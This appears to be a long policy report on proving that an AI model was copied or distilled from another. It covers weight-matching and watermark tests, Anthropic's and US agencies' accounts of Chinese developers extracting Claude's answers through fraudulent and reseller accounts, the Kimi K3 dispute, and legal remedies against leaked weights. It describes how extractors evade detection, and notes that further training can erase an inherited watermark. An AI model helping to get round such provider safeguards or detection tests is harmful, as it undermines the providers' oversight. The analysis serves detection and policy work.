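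The test by Zhu and colleagues comes closest to meeting this standard, because its p-values are exact under stated assumptions and can be small enough to remain significant after a search of millions of models. The test requires the suspect model's weights, which anyone can download if the model is open-weight. For a product like Cursor's Composer 2, which runs on company servers, a court could order disclosure to an expert under a confidentiality order, and a government customer could require similar disclosure in its contract. If the host is abroad and refuses to disclose the weights, the investigator may have only black-box evidence.

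A neutral party should run the test, because the owner of the original model has a commercial reason to find a match and the accused has a reason to supply altered weights. The tester could receive both models without showing either company the other's file. It could also check that the weights it received give the same answers as the product customers use. Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* reports that the Korean industry called for a scientific and transparent verification system after the Upstage dispute.

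The tester could screen models with an inexpensive black-box method, then compare the weights of those it flagged. In the screening example, this should clear nearly all of the 99 innocent developers before anyone publicly accused them. A registry could use the same procedure to check what developers disclose about their base models. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn against using Stemma as the sole basis for enforcement, and Wu and colleagues give a similar warning about TokenPrint.

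Even perfect attribution wouldn't decide every case. Weights can show that two models share an ancestor, but not whether the company had a licence or knew what its supplier had used. They also don't directly show how much computing went into the changes, which determines whether a modified model counts as a new one under the European Commission's one-third guideline.

A blind trial would settle most of the technical question. A neutral body could pay teams to make derivative models and hide their origin, then mix these with independent models that share architectures and training data. Testers would have to name each model's parent, or say that it had none, without being told which models were derivatives. To show with 95 percent confidence that a method's false-positive rate is below 1 in 1,000, the trial would need about 3,000 independent comparisons with no false positives. It should also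 include much larger models than most published tests, which use models with fewer than 100 billion parameters. K3 has 2.8 trillion, however, and nobody can afford to train dozens of independent models of that size just to measure an error rate.

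## Can training on another model's outputs be proved?

A provider can often show that someone collected its model's answers on a large scale, and can sometimes identify who did it. Proving that a particular model was trained on those answers is much harder, and nobody has published such proof for Kimi K3.

Tests that trace copied weights are no help here, because only text passes from the teacher to the student.

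A developer can also acquire that text innocently. People post chatbots' answers on forums and in code repositories, where developers collect them along with the rest of the web, and researchers publish datasets of AI answers for others to train on. A developer that never opened an account with Anthropic could still have plenty of Claude's writing in its training data. An accuser therefore has to show that the developer trained on a lot of the teacher's answers, and preferably that it got them directly from the teacher.

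The evidence comes either from the provider's account logs, which record who asked for which answers, or from traces in the finished model, which can show what it learned from. The logs don't record what happened to the answers afterwards, and the traces can't show who obtained the text.

### How a student inherits a watermark

A text watermark is a slight, secret bias in a model's choice of words. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) builds on a common design called a green list. Before the model produces each token, the provider's software combines the last two tokens with a secret key and uses the result to mark a random half of the vocabulary as green. It then makes the green tokens a little more likely.

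Suppose the model has written "the results were" and gives "strong" and "clear" each a 50 percent chance of coming next. If only "strong" is green and the software raises its score by 1, its chance rises to about 73 percent. The green list changes with the preceding words, so no single word is favoured often enough for a reader to notice. Someone with the key can count the green tokens, which make up about half of ordinary text and noticeably more of marked text.

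Training a student means raising the probability of whichever token came next in the training text. If that text came from a watermarked teacher, green tokens came next slightly too often, and the student learns this excess along with the mathematics or the grammar. The bias is usually weaker in the student, so the provider needs many samples to find it. If a share g of the student's choices in n different contexts is green, a cautious estimate of the p-value is:

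p = exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²)

If a student model picks green tokens 52 percent of the time in 1,000 contexts, the p-value is 0.45, which is useless as evidence. At the same rate in 10,000 contexts, the p-value is about 0.0003.

### Making the mark easier to learn

Each push towards a green token may be a push away from a better one, so a strong watermark makes the answers worse. In their February 2026 paper, Xu and colleagues try to get more evidence for the same loss of quality. They use a small stand-in model to estimate which words a student is likely to pick up, and push mainly on those. If the stand-in gives a token probability q, and gives all the green tokens together probability L, the push is:

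- q × (1 − L) for a green token
- −q × L for any other token

When L is 0.5, a green word that the stand-in gives a 40 percent probability gets a push of 0.2. A green word with a probability of 0.1 percent gets a push of only 0.0005, so the software hardly ever forces an odd word into a sentence.

The tests used teachers of 7 billion parameters and students of about 3 billion, on school mathematics, conversation and programming. The method beat the ordinary green list in all three, even when the student came from a different model family than the stand-in. On the mathematics problems, at the same level of teacher accuracy, it lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01. This is still weak evidence, because 1 in 100 models that weren't trained on the teacher's outputs would score as well, but more queries would strengthen it.

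A provider that doesn't want to degrade everyone's answers would probably mark only suspicious traffic. A student model could then train on a mixture of marked and unmarked answers, and in the experiments the evidence weakened as the marked share fell. The new method lost its advantage over the old one when that share was small. The test contexts also came from the questions used to produce the training data, with fresh answers. A provider with logs of a suspect's queries could reuse those questions, but an outside investigator would have to guess them.

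### Ranking the real key against decoys

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, look for an inherited watermark without counting green tokens at all. Their test, published in October by researchers at Meta, works like this:

1. Ask the suspect model about 1,900 questions in one subject, such as mathematics.
2. Take a small, known model and calculate the direction in which its weights would move if it trained on the suspect's answers.
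3. Do the same with the teacher's answers, marked with the real key, and then with 999 decoy keys that the provider never used.
4. Remove the movement that unmarked models' answers also cause, and rank the 1,000 keys by how closely they match the suspect.

If the suspect model learned nothing from text marked with the real key, that key is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of 1,000 keys. If it ranks first, the p-value is therefore 1 in 1,000, whatever the suspect's architecture. This is a better basis for proof than a similarity score with an arbitrary threshold.

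For each version of the watermark, the researchers distilled 1,200 students from one teacher, using 24 different starting models. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the test detected 79 percent of the students when the watermark depended on one token of context and 45 percent when it depended on three. The best earlier method detected 29 percent and 1.3 percent in the same two cases. Most of the students the test missed had failed to learn the mathematics.

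The test did no better than chance when 10 percent or less of the training answers were watermarked. It also depended on asking about the right subject, so a provider that guesses wrong could easily clear a developer that had trained on its outputs. With the three-token watermark and the false-alarm rate relaxed to 1 percent, the test detected 83 percent of one group of student models when the questions covered the kind of mathematics they had trained on, but 4 percent when they covered programming and 1 percent when they covered general conversation.

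Further training is the test's most serious weakness. After the students trained on unmarked reasoning text, the test identified only 1 or 2 percent of them. Large developers normally train in several stages, so a developer could hide the mark without meaning to. Reinforcement learning, in which the software rewards successful attempts at a task, reduced detection much less. The largest student had 8.2 billion parameters, and K3 is about 340 times that size.

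The watermark was still in the weights, though. A different test, which needs the student's weights and the exact answers it trained on, caught 82 to 97 percent of the same retrained students at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Chang and colleagues treat this test as idealised because an investigator who can only query the suspect has neither the weights nor the answers. But a provider that kept its logs might have the answers, and anyone can download the weights of an open model. Logs and watermark traces together could be much stronger evidence than either alone, provided the teacher was watermarked at the time.

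### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Most models already in circulation learned from teachers that carried no watermark. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, a July paper, offer a way to investigate those by comparing the suspect with an earlier version of itself. For each possible teacher, they calculate:

score = earlier version's error on the teacher's answers − suspect's error on the same answers

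The error is the quantity that training reduces, averaged over the tokens. Suppose it falls from 1.4 to 1.0 on one model's answers and from 1.3 to 1.2 on another's. The scores are the differences, 0.4 and 0.1, so the first model is more likely to be the teacher. The subtraction matters because some models write text that any other model can easily predict. Without the subtraction, the measure usually picked the wrong teacher.

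The researchers distilled small students from three teachers and kept the 19 that improved at mathematics. Their method picked the right teacher from four candidates every time. It also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of seven public models whose makers had openly trained them on its answers. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

All of those tests assumed that the true teacher was on the list. Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher was harder. When the researchers set a threshold using other students of the same teachers, the method detected 13 of the 19 students and produced no false positives. But it detected only one of the seven students of Llama 3.3, which doesn't write out its reasoning. When the researchers set the threshold without using the teacher in question, and then took that teacher off the list, the method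 wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases.

The method also requires access to the suspect model's probabilities and to the teacher's reasoning as well as its final answers. With only the final answers from DeepSeek-R1, identification of its students fell from perfect to zero. Providers of closed models often hide the reasoning or release only a summary, so an outsider usually couldn't run the test when the teacher is a closed model.

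The earlier version should also predate any training on the teacher's outputs. For K3, an older Kimi model would be the obvious choice, but Anthropic alleges that Moonshot was already collecting Claude's answers by then. If so, the older model may have picked up some of Claude's traits, and the comparison would understate how much K3 learned from Claude.

Rawat and colleagues also tried the method on some cases where the answer wasn't known. The best match for Alibaba's QwQ-32B was DeepSeek-R1, which came out two months before it. For DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 was near the top. The best matches for OpenAI's own GPT-OSS were DeepSeek-R1 and an early version of QwQ, but this does not establish that OpenAI distilled Chinese models. The researchers call that conclusion highly uncertain because all of these models may share an influence from o1, and because they had no suitable earlier version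 of GPT-OSS to compare it with. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which helped fund the research and has accused DeepSeek of distillation, though the GPT-OSS result does not favor the company.

### How many accusations would be wrong

Suppose a regulator tests 200 models, of which 10 were distilled from a certain provider's model. The test catches 90 percent of distilled models and has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent:

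- 10 × 0.90 = 9 correct accusations
- 190 × 0.01 = 1.9 false accusations

The regulator would accuse about 11 developers, about 2 of them wrongly. If only 2 of the 200 models were distilled, the same test would produce an average of 1.8 correct accusations and 2 false ones, so just over half of the accused would be innocent.

A stricter test would catch fewer distillers but make false accusations less likely. At the rates Chang and colleagues measured for the three-token watermark, 45 percent detection and 0.1 percent false alarms, the regulator would catch 4 or 5 of the 10 distillers and would probably accuse nobody falsely. The stricter test is the better choice before imposing sanctions, but the first is adequate if a match only leads to an audit. Both calculations rely on laboratory error rates, which may not hold for a model made in several stages by a developer trying to hide the distillation.

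Even a correct match does not show how the developer got the other model's answers. The developer may have bought them from a data supplier, downloaded them from a public dataset, or had the provider's permission to use them. An investigator needs other records to tell which.

### What the account logs show

The most detailed public account of such records is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In February the company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell commercial access to Claude in China.

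| Developer | Exchanges | What the queries sought | How Anthropic identified the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other answers, and safe replies to politically sensitive questions | Metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, data analysis and image understanding | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
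| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Single queries often looked harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning completely. The prompt looked suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers that were already complete, which has little use except as training material.

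Much of the traffic came through resellers. One ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation queries with those of unrelated customers, so separating them takes judgement. Anthropic had high confidence in its attributions, and some industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. However, the post gives totals and a reconstructed prompt but no account records that an outsider could check.

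The totals also don't measure how much the answers mattered. If each of Moonshot's exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, they would total 3.4 billion, about 0.02 percent of the 15.1 trillion tokens used in the main pretraining stage of the largest K2-Horizon model. But developers use distilled answers mostly after pretraining, when far less text can have a large effect. Chang and colleagues' student models each learned from only 1,900 worked solutions.

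Anthropic competes with all three companies, and it used the findings to defend the chip controls it has long supported. It argued that if Chinese models are good because their developers copied American ones, their progress doesn't show that the controls have failed. This argument may be right, but it gives Anthropic a reason to emphasise distillation and play down the developers' own research.

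### The September advisory

In an April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told federal agencies that actors, most of them based in China, were using proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The memo came shortly before President Trump was due to visit Beijing.

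In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) have extracted billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

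Unlike Anthropic, the agencies connect the collection to finished models. They allege that DeepSeek used the answers to train its R1 and V3 models, and that its widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million excludes the value of the distilled data. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by the middle of this year.

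The advisory also lists signs for providers to look for: accounts active around the clock, new subscriptions that hit their limits almost immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. An honest company running an automated product on Claude might show some of these signs too. Evidence that ties an account to a named developer is stronger, such as the metadata that Anthropic traced to Moonshot's staff.

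The agencies' only claim about the Chinese state's role was that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that a government can be aware of such campaigns without directing them, and that the agencies called even awareness only likely.

Anthropic's account and the advisory together are good evidence that people working for several of these companies collected American models' answers on a very large scale and disguised it. The two sources aren't fully independent, because Anthropic shares its technical findings with the authorities and some of the agencies' evidence may have come from the providers. The public evidence that the answers shaped particular models is weaker. The effort that went into collecting them makes it plausible that they were used in training, but it doesn't show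 how much they affected any model.

The agencies also have interests. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, warned that distillation campaigns "threaten to close the gap in advancements made by American companies", so the advisory is partly a defence of an American industry. The State Department argued in an April cable to its diplomats that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original system". Both claims could be true of different skills, but the first would help an appeal for better defences, and the second a campaign to put foreign customers off Chinese models.

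### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot released K3, Kratsios wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable". The post, quoted in The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, gives no dates or number of exchanges. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform that could switch quickly between routes into American models to avoid detection. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that the accusation was specifically about Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful public model.

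Given the dates, Fable 5's answers can hardly have contributed much to K3's pretraining. Fable 5 was available from 9 June until Anthropic switched it off on 12 June, and it came back on 1 July. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, 15 days later. Pretraining probably took at least two weeks on the reported cluster, and several more stages had to follow before release.

Moonshot could still have collected Fable's answers in June and had nearly five weeks to fine-tune K3 on them, or collected them in July and fine-tuned K3 in a final stage lasting a few days. Three days in June may have been enough to collect them. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The timeline makes it unlikely that K3 owes most of its ability to Fable, but it doesn't rule out some late distillation.

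Suspicion began before Kratsios's post, with a screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then published a statistical analysis of K3's answers, which found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. This is decent evidence that K3 trained on text from some Claude model. It doesn't point to Fable in particular, because older Claude models also call themselves Claude, and it doesn't show whether the text came from Moonshot's own queries or from the web.

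The US Treasury claims to have found watermarks, which could be much stronger evidence, but it hasn't published them. The claim is also puzzling because Chang and colleagues, citing Anthropic, say the company's text watermarks began with Claude models released from August 2026, two months after Fable 5 and several weeks after K3. Anthropic may have tested an unannounced watermark earlier, or officials may have used "watermark" loosely for another telltale trait, such as K3's tendency to call itself Claude. Unless the Treasury publishes its test, nobody outside the government can tell whether the claim is strong, weak or mistaken.

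TechRadar's *FBI, NSA warn Chinese AI companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba* reports that the September advisory lists K3 among the models that Chinese companies were training and Fable 5 among those they targeted. This adds a little support to the White House's account, but listing the two models separately doesn't establish that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable.

Outside researchers were sceptical of the charge from the start. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that they pointed to the lack of evidence, and that some highlighted K3's technical innovations. These innovations show that Moonshot does serious research of its own, but it could also have distilled Claude.

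The Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios's remarks "entirely unfounded" and accused Americans of smearing China's achievements. When the advisory came out, the embassy's spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation, which is narrower than denying that it ever trained on Claude's answers, and a company facing the threat of sanctions has good reason to choose its words carefully.

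The White House also had something to gain. An open Chinese model had just come close to Fable's performance, a month after the government itself had forced Fable offline. Distillation could explain this without anyone having to admit that the chip controls were working badly or that Moonshot's engineers were very good. Kratsios's other explanation was that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. Anthropic would benefit from penalties on a cheaper competitor, though it is also best placed to know what happened. The Standard quotes a comment from its policy executive, Sarah Heck, about the dangers of Chinese theft in general.

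The accuser's interest in the accusation doesn't make it false, and Moonshot's alleged record with earlier Claude models makes it more plausible. But the public evidence falls well short of showing that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable, and even further short of showing how much any such training improved K3.

### What disclosure would settle a case

The simplest proof would be to compare the two companies' data, which requires no watermark. Anthropic could give a neutral auditor the answers it sent to the suspect accounts, and Moonshot could give the same auditor the data it used to fine-tune K3. If thousands of long answers appeared in both, coincidence could not explain the match. The auditor could then see at which stage Moonshot had used the answers and what share of the data they accounted for. To measure their effect, someone would have to repeat the fine-tuning without them and compare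 the two models. That would be expensive for a model as big as K3, but much cheaper than repeating the whole training run.

A developer could reword the other model's answers before training on them, or remove the incriminating files before an audit. The auditor would therefore want records that nobody could have edited after the dispute began. Developers could provide these by depositing a cryptographic hash of each dataset with a third party as they go along, which would expose later changes without revealing the contents.

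If reliable records showed that Moonshot had finalized K3's training data before 9 June, the charge that it trained K3 on Fable's outputs would fail, although a charge about older Claude models might still hold. The US government could publish how many exchanges with Fable it has traced to Moonshot, when they took place and what ties the accounts to the company. If the government does have a watermark test, a neutral laboratory could run it on K3 and on a set of models with no connection to Claude, and repeat it with decoy keys, without making the real key public.

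Both sides have reasons to refuse. Anthropic would reveal how it catches disguised accounts, which would help the next group avoid detection. Moonshot would expose its methods to a competitor and perhaps its data to copyright claims. Keeping the evidence confidential would address some of these objections, but Moonshot is unlikely to accept an auditor chosen by the US government.

Some decisions don't require knowing whether K3 was trained on another model's outputs. A provider can close an account for breaking its terms without knowing what the customer built. Under H.R. 8283, good logs might support a penalty even if no test found a trace in the finished model.

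## Can rules reach copies already in circulation?

Rules can make most established companies stop hosting, selling or openly using a published model. They seldom reach a private person who already has a copy, and an order to the developer doesn't help, because the developer can't delete files from other people's computers. How much this matters depends on the rule's purpose. A ban may protect companies from a model's hidden flaws without stopping criminals from using it.

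### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It sent the weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted a licence that forbade commercial use. About a week later, someone posted the weights as a torrent on the message board 4chan. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of it on to others, so there is no central server for a court to shut down.

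Meta could still act against websites. American copyright law generally protects a site from liability for its users' uploads if it promptly removes material after a valid complaint, so most sites comply without waiting for a court order. Meta sent complaints to Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. GitHub even took down a small program that only helped people download the files. But a converted copy of the smallest LLaMA stayed on Hugging Face for months, and many researchers built on it.

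Some developers tried to respect Meta's licence. The team behind Vicuna, a chatbot made by fine-tuning LLaMA, published only the differences between its weights and Meta's, so users would have to get the original from Meta. But anyone with the leaked copy could add the differences to it just as easily.

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, which most companies could use commercially for free, and the leaked models soon mattered much less. The complaints had probably kept some companies from building products on LLaMA but didn't get the leaked copies back. When Mistral's Miqu-70B leaked in January 2024, the company's chief executive left a comment on its Hugging Face page suggesting that the uploader consider giving credit, but didn't demand its removal.

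### From the developer to the private user

The developer is the easiest party to find, but it can do little once the weights are in circulation. It can close its own service, take down the official download page and keep its next model private.

A hosting site can remove a file within hours and use its hash to block exact copies. Altered copies are harder to block because the site would need the provenance tests described earlier. Users can also go to another site. In May 2025, pressure from payment companies led Civitai, a site for image models, to ban add-on files that make a model depict a particular real person. By July, users had moved more than 5,000 of these files to Hugging Face, according to the news site 404 Media.

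A cloud provider's ability to restrict the use of a model depends on what it sells. If it offers ready-made access to open models, it chooses which ones to list and can quickly drop one. If it rents out bare machines, it usually doesn't know what customers run on them and would have to inspect their files to find out. Regulators still have some leverage over private users of the largest models, who would almost certainly have to rent accelerators to run them.

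Businesses are easy to identify and usually want to obey the law. Airbnb said it used Chinese open-source models only through approved US-based service providers, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. An order to those providers could have cut off Airbnb's use without anyone contacting Airbnb. A private user who runs a model on her own computer leaves no comparable record, and the police have little reason to look for the file unless they already suspect her of something.

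The main legal remedies reach different people along this chain.

| Remedy | Whom it binds | Example | Can it reach a private copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deletion order | The company that misused the data | Everalbum, 2021 | No |
| EU restriction, withdrawal or recall | The model's provider | None yet | No |
| Licence terms | People who accept the licence or need it to copy lawfully | *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, 2008 | In theory |
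| Copyright in the training material | People who copy or deal in the model, if it contains a copy of the work | *GEMA v OpenAI*, 2025 | Possibly in Germany, probably not in England |
| Procurement ban | Government agencies and their contractors | DeepSeek order, 2026 | No |
| US powers over foreign technology | People and companies under US jurisdiction | Kaspersky, 2024 | On paper |

### Orders to delete a model

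The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has made several companies delete models they built with improperly obtained data. Everalbum ran a photo-storage app and used some customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled customers about the technology and had kept photos after people closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photos, as well as the models and algorithms it had developed with them.

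The FTC went a little further in 2023 with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose face-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms made from them, and tell third parties to do the same. Both cases ended in settlements, so they don't show how far a court would let the FTC go if a company contested such an order.

Deletion worked as a remedy because a known company controlled the models. If Everalbum had published its weights, the FTC could have ordered it to take down the official page and perhaps to write to known recipients. But the FTC couldn't have used that order to punish someone who had downloaded the weights and had no connection with the company, so others might have kept their copies after Everalbum deleted its own.

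### Withdrawal and recall in the European Union

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also ask for milder measures, such as steps to reduce a serious risk, and can discuss the problem with the provider first. A provider that refuses a measure risks the same maximum fine as one that fails to notify the Commission of its model.

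The Commission's powers to order a withdrawal or recall took effect only in August 2026, and it doesn't appear to have used them by early December. The Act defines both terms for AI systems, the products in which people use models. Withdrawal means stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting it back from users, taking it out of service or disabling it. A provider can do all of this with a hosted model. If the weights have been published, the provider can take down its own page, which is close to a withdrawal, but it can't recall copies already downloaded. The Commission would need another law to act against a website that had copied the files.

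Italy's data protection authority took a comparable step against DeepSeek in January 2025. It ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian versions of Apple's and Google's stores. Italians could still download DeepSeek's weights and run them on their own machines. That made sense for a privacy order, because people who run the model at home don't send their questions to China. If the concern had been that the model helped people build weapons, the same order would not have stopped the most worrying users from running it themselves.

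### Licence terms

A licence can set conditions on what people do with weights, and American courts will enforce such conditions on free software. *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) concerned a program for model railways that its author gave away on condition that users credit the original. A federal appeals court held that breaking such a condition could infringe copyright. The author could then ask for an injunction, which is much more useful than damages when the product is free.

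A developer that wants to rely on this ruling must first show that it owns a copyright in the weights, and the law on that is unsettled. Without one, it has only a contract claim against people who accepted the licence, and someone who got the file from a friend may never have accepted it. No court appears to have ordered anyone to stop running open weights for breaching a licence.

Many licences also contain few conditions to enforce. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, according to National Law Review, and that licence allows almost any use if the copyright notice stays with the files. Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 added only a requirement that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. The House committees report that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.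 These terms apply to companies worth suing, and they mostly protect the developer's income or reputation.

### Whether the weights are themselves a copy

An author or photographer whose work was used to train a model might have a much stronger claim if the model's weights count as a copy of the work. Each download could then be another infringement. Courts in London and Munich considered whether weights count as a copy a week apart in November 2025 and reached different results.

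In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained partly on Getty's photographs. Getty dropped its main claim about copying during training because the evidence indicated that the training had happened on servers outside the United Kingdom, as Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains. That left Getty with a claim of secondary infringement, which covers people who import or deal in an "article" that is an "infringing copy".

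Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that an article can be an electronic copy in intangible form, rejecting Stability's argument that it must be a physical object (reasoning quoted in Wiggin, 2025). This helps copyright owners because a downloaded file could qualify. But she also decided that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it had never stored Getty's pictures. She called the weights "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory).

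Getty's appeal is largely about whether an infringing copy has to contain an actual copy, because Getty did not argue at trial that Stable Diffusion stored copies of its works (Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI Getty granted permission to appeal*). The judge gave permission to appeal because the question was "both novel and important" and could affect software generally, according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. The case came before the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, but there appears to have been no judgment by early December.

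A win for Getty would affect downloads far more than hosted services. Under the High Court's ruling, using a model on a foreign server from England doesn't count as importing it, but downloading the weights may. The statute exempts imports for private and domestic use, so this form of liability would apply to businesses with copies of Stable Diffusion, and most hobbyists would be exempt.

In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over nine songs whose lyrics GPT-4 and GPT-4o had learned. Simple requests, such as asking for a song's chorus, could produce large parts of the lyrics almost word for word. The court concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this was legally a reproduction, even though the text existed only as probability values in the parameters. Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* adds that the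 court rejected OpenAI's reliance on an exception for text and data mining, and held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the infringing answers. The court prohibited further reproduction and awarded damages, according to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*.

OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court (Music Week's *GEMA wins court ruling on breach of copyright*). The company argues that models learn statistical relationships and don't store copies of their training data that anyone can simply retrieve (Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026)).

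The Munich court has since ruled the same way against Suno, whose model generates music. The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards some of the original but still counts as a copy. It found that memorising the songs in the model and offering the model to the public were separate infringements, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Suno has said it may appeal.

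*The Freelance* describes the Suno ruling as directly contradicting *Getty*, but the evidence in the two cases also differed. GEMA could show that the models reproduced songs, whereas Getty hadn't claimed that Stable Diffusion stored its pictures. An English judge might rule differently on a model that reproduced whole lyrics, even if the law didn't change.

If the German reasoning survives appeal, a website that offers open-weight models containing memorised lyrics might infringe by offering them, and each German company that downloads the weights might infringe again. Even a private user could be at risk, since German law allows some copying for private use but not from an obviously unlawful source. OpenAI and Suno kept their models on servers, so neither ruling addressed the distribution of weights. GEMA would probably start with the hosting sites and would be unlikely to pursue private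 users.

Copyright is also a poor basis for choosing which models to remove if the aim is safety. A court could ban a harmless model because it can reproduce a pop song's lyrics, while a model that is very good at finding security holes stays online because its developer filtered out the lyrics.

### The DeepSeek removal order

The US order against DeepSeek is the clearest recent example of a government removing a model from use. The Department of Homeland Security issued it on 24 July 2026 and made it public in October. Civilian agencies had to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. They also had to remove other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order doesn't ban private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

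The order is authorised by the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A council of agencies investigates a supplier and recommends action. DHS, the defence secretary or the Director of National Intelligence can then issue an order for the systems each oversees. The supplier has 30 days to respond to a recommendation and can challenge an order in the federal appeals court in Washington. The first order under the act came only in September 2025, against the Swiss security company Acronis (Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*).

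According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems*, DHS acted against DeepSeek partly because it worried that government employees' questions could end up on servers in China and that the models themselves might contain malware or other vulnerabilities. To support the second worry, it cited flaws researchers had found in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Those flaws are fairly weak evidence about the weights, because an app can be insecure even if the model behind it isn't. An agency that ran DeepSeek's weights on its own isolated server would avoid much of the risk of data reaching China, but the order covers that use too.

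Agencies had 60 days from July to request an exception (ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*). For contractors whose contracts contain the relevant clause, Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) sets out three duties:

- make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors supplied DeepSeek products to the government or used them on its contracts;
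- report anything they find within three business days;
- keep DeepSeek products out of civilian agency contracts from then on.

The contract rules define a reasonable inquiry as a search for information the company already has, and they don't require an audit. A contractor that bought a chatbot built on a renamed DeepSeek derivative could therefore check its records, find nothing and satisfy the duty to inquire, while the derivative stayed in use.

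The phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" is also vague. It presumably covers a fine-tuned DeepSeek model, but it is less clear whether it covers a model that started from Meta's weights and was trained on DeepSeek's answers, or an ordinary program that a developer wrote with DeepSeek's help. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that parallel orders from the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence define the covered products more narrowly. A supplier may therefore have to remove a tool from its work for a civilian agency but not for the military.

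Congress has considered broader bans. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025, would stop agencies from using models from companies tied to China and other adversaries without special approval, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Moves to Block CCP-Linked AI From US Agencies*. It would also require the council to keep a database of such models. Seventeen months later, the House committees were still asking for a ban on all Chinese-developed models in federal systems and contract work.

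A ban that broad would have to specify whether it covers models built on banned ones. The United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think reasoning model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore moved its national model, SEA-LION, to a Qwen base, as National Law Review notes. If the ban covered all derivatives, an American contractor couldn't use either government's model. If it didn't, a Chinese developer's weights could enter federal systems through a company in a friendly country.

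### The Commerce Department's power over foreign technology

Procurement rules bind only the government and its suppliers. The Commerce Department has a much broader power under a 2019 executive order on information and communications technology. It can prohibit Americans from buying, importing, installing or using technology from companies under a foreign adversary's control if it finds an unacceptable risk to national security. In principle, that could include a private person downloading a Chinese model.

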